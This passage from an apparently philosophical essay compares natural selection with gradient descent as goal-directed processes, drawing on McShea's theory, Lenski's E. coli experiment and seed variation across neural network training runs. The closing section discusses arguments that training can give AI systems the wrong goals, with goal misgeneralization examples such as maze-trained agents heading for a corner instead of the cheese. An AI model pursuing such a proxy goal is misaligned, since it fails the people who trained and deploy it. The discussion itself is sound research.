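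If McShea is right, the fourth premise fails on much the same account of goals that supports the first.

### Objections to McShea

Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, classes McShea's theory as externalist because it places the source of direction outside the organism. Rama criticises other externalist theories, but part of the criticism applies here. The philosopher Denis Walsh, whom Rama quotes, argues that organisms change the conditions they respond to. For example, trees that grow taller to reach the light also shade their neighbours, so growing taller still becomes an advantage. If the field moves because the lineage does, the lineage may have no fixed end to reach.

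McShea requires a field to stay stable for a long time relative to changes in the lineage, but only in the respects that matter to the trait. Aldabra stayed free of predators while the rails lost the ability to fly, and changes in its vegetation would have made no difference. McShea's further claim that the field is stable in this way wherever selection occurs seems too strong, because selection on the trees continues even though every gain in height changes which height is best.

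In *Natural Selection, Plasticity, and the Rationale for Largest-Scale Trends*, Desmond describes a further difficulty for large-scale trends. Selection adapts organisms only to their local environment, and environments vary greatly over time, so a trend across the whole history of life depends on which environments happen to occur. A large body is an advantage in many places, but large mammals tend to become smaller on islands, and mass extinctions often interrupt trends in body size. Desmond thinks adaptations to change itself could be an exception, because every environment varies.

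McShea can accept most of this argument without giving up the theory, which doesn't say that trends are inevitable. But the argument limits how much plasticity a trend can have. If a lineage that grew larger would have shrunk under a different sequence of environments, then it was heading for large size only given the sequence that occurred.

Under the theory, many processes also count as goal-directed. In the virus that causes COVID-19, mutations replace other letters of the genetic code, especially C, with U more often than expected by chance. The share of U rises until it becomes so harmful that selection prevents a further increase. McShea counts this rise as goal-directed, even though selection works against it, because the share would climb back if something lowered it.

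On McShea's account, even random change can be goal-directed. If the first birds were close to the smallest size at which a bird can live, their descendants could spread only towards larger sizes, and the average would rise although nothing favoured large birds. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed because the lower limit on size is physical. A similar rise in the number of limbs would not count, because its lower limit, zero, is mathematical. Yet the two trends could be equally persistent and plastic, so the distinction must depend on something other than persistence and plasticity.

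McShea accepts that the theory makes goals common, and suggests that having a goal may involve less than people think. The theory does exclude some things, such as one billiard ball striking another, or a series of changes that go the same way by chance.

Okasha questions Mayr and Nagel's shared assumption that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class that exists whether or not people recognize it. Attributing a goal to a process might instead be a useful way of thinking about it, or a misleading one. Garson, in *Ageing and the Goal of Evolution*, argues that it has been misleading in research on ageing. Writers in that field have long described reproduction as nature's goal, which makes animals past breeding age look dispensable. But whether populations converge is a question of fact that researchers can investigate without deciding what to call a goal.

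### Twelve populations in one environment

Training runs with different seeds share their loss, data and architecture, so their biological counterpart is a set of populations that evolve separately in the same constant environment. Separate branches of life, such as insects and mammals, are more like networks with different architectures trained on different data. Even rerunning evolution from around the level of the jellyfish, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, would be a poor match for changing the seed, because each species would live among others that had also evolved differently, which would change its environment.

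A much closer match is the experiment that the microbiologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski 2017) explains that the bacteria live in flasks where the glucose supply limits their growth. Every day, the researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in six to seven generations. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so all the variation in a population comes from its own mutations. By 2026 the experiment had passed 80,000 generations, according to *Simulating the host niche*.

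The founders of all twelve populations were practically identical, apart from a genetic marker that doesn't affect growth in these conditions. The experiment therefore tests whether chance events change the outcome, and gives little evidence about populations that start out very different. The equivalent test in machine learning would give every run the same starting weights and vary only the order of the data. Sharing starting weights matters less than it might seem, since Jordan found that changing a single bit of them makes networks disagree as much as changing the seed does.

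The researchers measure fitness by having an evolved population compete with a reference strain and dividing the population's growth rate by the strain's. After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, while two populations typically differed in fitness by only a few per cent.

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) used more than 1,100 competitions to measure later differences in fitness among nine of the populations. The standard deviation between populations was 4.4% at generation 40,000 and 5.1% at 60,000, so they were not growing more alike. By contrast, longer training made the runs of Jordan's image classifiers much more equal in quality. Part of the reason may be that accuracy can't exceed 100%, whereas fitness has no known ceiling.

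Much of the spread came from four unusual populations. Three had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than normal, and all three were fitter than the other six. The fourth was at least 4% less fit than any other. It also improved the least, by 2.5% over the last 20,000 generations, compared with an average of 5.1%. Lenski and colleagues suggest that it had reached a region of possible genomes with less room for improvement. A training run can similarly reach a poor region of weight space. Among the other five populations, the standard deviation was under 2%.

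None of the nine populations had stopped improving. Earlier work had fitted two formulas to the first 50,000 generations, where *w* is the average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

*w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

The first model levels off at 1.70, while the second keeps rising without limit, though ever more slowly. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the first predicts a gain of 1.3% and the second 3.9%. The measured gain was 5.1%, so the data show no sign of a final state. The populations are moving in the same direction at roughly the same pace. Logistic regression on separable data is similar in that gradient descent keeps lowering the loss without ever reaching its limit.

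Researchers have also sequenced 264 samples from the twelve populations. In lineages with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the protein-coding genes, but two populations rarely had exactly the same mutation. Lenski takes this as evidence that selection caused the convergence, since many different changes to one gene can bring a similar benefit. If the cause were that some spots in the DNA mutated more often, the identical change would keep recurring.

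The liquid the bacteria grow in has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on it. None of the others had done so by generation 66,000, although each had produced billions of mutations. The ability required a rearrangement of DNA that switched on a transporter gene, and efficient growth on citrate also depended on other mutations.

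In *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012) found that three of the other populations had come to need citrate to grow best on glucose, because citrate binds iron.

Lenski and colleagues left the population that eats citrate out of their comparison because the standard fitness test doesn't work for it. They also left out two populations that no longer formed colonies they could count reliably. Their figures therefore cover only the populations that still behaved similarly enough to compare.

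| Level | Networks trained with one recipe | Bacteria in one environment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or fitness | Usually nearly equal, with occasional failed or damaged runs | Similar large gains, with typical pairs a few per cent apart |
| Behaviour | Mostly the same answers on familiar data, sometimes very different ones on new kinds of input | Better growth on glucose in all, growth on citrate in only one |
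| Internal organization | Similar broad categories, different details | Changes in many of the same metabolic and regulatory genes, often with unclear effects |
| Weights or genome | Far apart, and hard to line up | Rarely the same mutations |

The comparison is rough, especially in the third row, but in both columns agreement is closest in the overall score and weakest in the fine details. An ability that needs several changes at once may appear in only some cases, as when only some small Pythia models learned to copy a string of tokens. Genomes are easier to compare than weights because all the populations inherited the same genes, while hidden units have no fixed identity.

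If "the same end" means a high level of adaptation to one environment, these bacterial populations come close to all reaching it, which counts against the fourth premise. If it means the same abilities or the same genome, the fourth premise is true of them, but the second premise is false of many networks. Neither reading gives the argument both premises it needs. Twelve populations of one species can't show how repeatable evolution is in the wild, but a wild population, unlike most training runs, doesn't have a fixed environment.

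### Differences that remain

Engineers specify the loss and normally keep it fixed during training, but nobody specifies fitness, which can change as the population changes. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports this even in Lenski's deliberately simple flasks, where the benefit of an early mutation often depended on how widespread it already was. In some of the populations, separate lineages have coexisted for over 10,000 generations, which *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* attributes to ecological interactions. In one such population, one lineage competes better for glucose, and the other is better at using the acetate that the bacteria excrete. An ordinary training run has no counterpart to this because it has a single set of weights and no competitors.

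When fitness depends on competitors, selection can even cycle. Lenski mentions a yeast experiment in which a second type could beat the first and a third could beat the second, but the first could beat the third. Selection drove each replacement, yet fitness declined in the long term. Gradient descent with small steps and the full data can't cycle like this on a fixed loss.

This would be a real difference in plasticity, since a process that goes in circles has no endpoint that it reaches from every starting point. But the difference comes from the objective rather than the method of pursuing it. Two networks trained against each other can also go in circles, because the loss of each depends on the other's current weights. Selection doesn't always go in circles, either. Researchers found no significant sign of it in hundreds of competitions between samples from one of Lenski's populations.

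Engineers also choose the starting weights and discard runs that fail. Suppose 70% of runs reach a loss of 2 and the rest get stuck at 3. The standard deviation of the final losses is 0.46. If the engineers drop the stuck runs, it falls to zero, even though gradient descent works no better. Van der Wal and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the two runs with loss spikes in their results. But engineers have usually adjusted a well-known recipe until most seeds work, which is an earlier form of selection.

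Extinction hides failures in a similar way, since extinct lineages have no living descendants to compare. Lenski's team can restart a population from frozen samples after an accident, much as engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy. Gradient descent and the engineers together are like Flint's ball with its robot helper, so how much of the apparent plasticity belongs to gradient descent itself depends on how much the engineers intervened.

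Engineers can give a training recipe a new target by changing the data or the loss, and people can redirect selection by changing the environment or choosing which animals breed. In the 1880s, William Dallinger kept three species of protozoa and gradually raised the temperature over several years. New strains appeared that could grow at temperatures that killed the original ones, though Lenski notes that they may have been present from the beginning or have been contaminants. In nature, nobody sets the target. That affects whether anyone intended the result, but not whether the process would reach it from many starting points.

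### The contrast in arguments about AI risk

Yudkowsky and Soares treat human evolution as a precedent for AI systems that want the wrong things. This precedent could still apply if gradient descent had a goal and evolution had none, because a process directed at one goal can produce something directed at another. A critic therefore couldn't conclude from this difference alone that training would pass its goal on to the model.

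Okasha discusses an animal example of this from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton change their depth during the day, and experiments with artificial light could show that they do so to keep the light around them roughly constant. Selection probably favoured this behaviour for something that usually goes along with a certain level of light, such as safety from predators, rather than for the light itself. On McShea's account, selection steered the lineage towards better adaptation. The plankton themselves follow the light, and would presumably follow a lamp even if it led them to predators. Training can have a similar result, as it did for the simulated mice that headed for the corner of a maze instead of the cheese.

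Pope's objection that AI training lacks evolution's two-level structure doesn't depend on plasticity. If it is correct, the human precedent is weak even if selection is as plastic as gradient descent. Otherwise, greater plasticity in gradient descent would provide little reassurance, because every seed might still lead to the same wrong goal.
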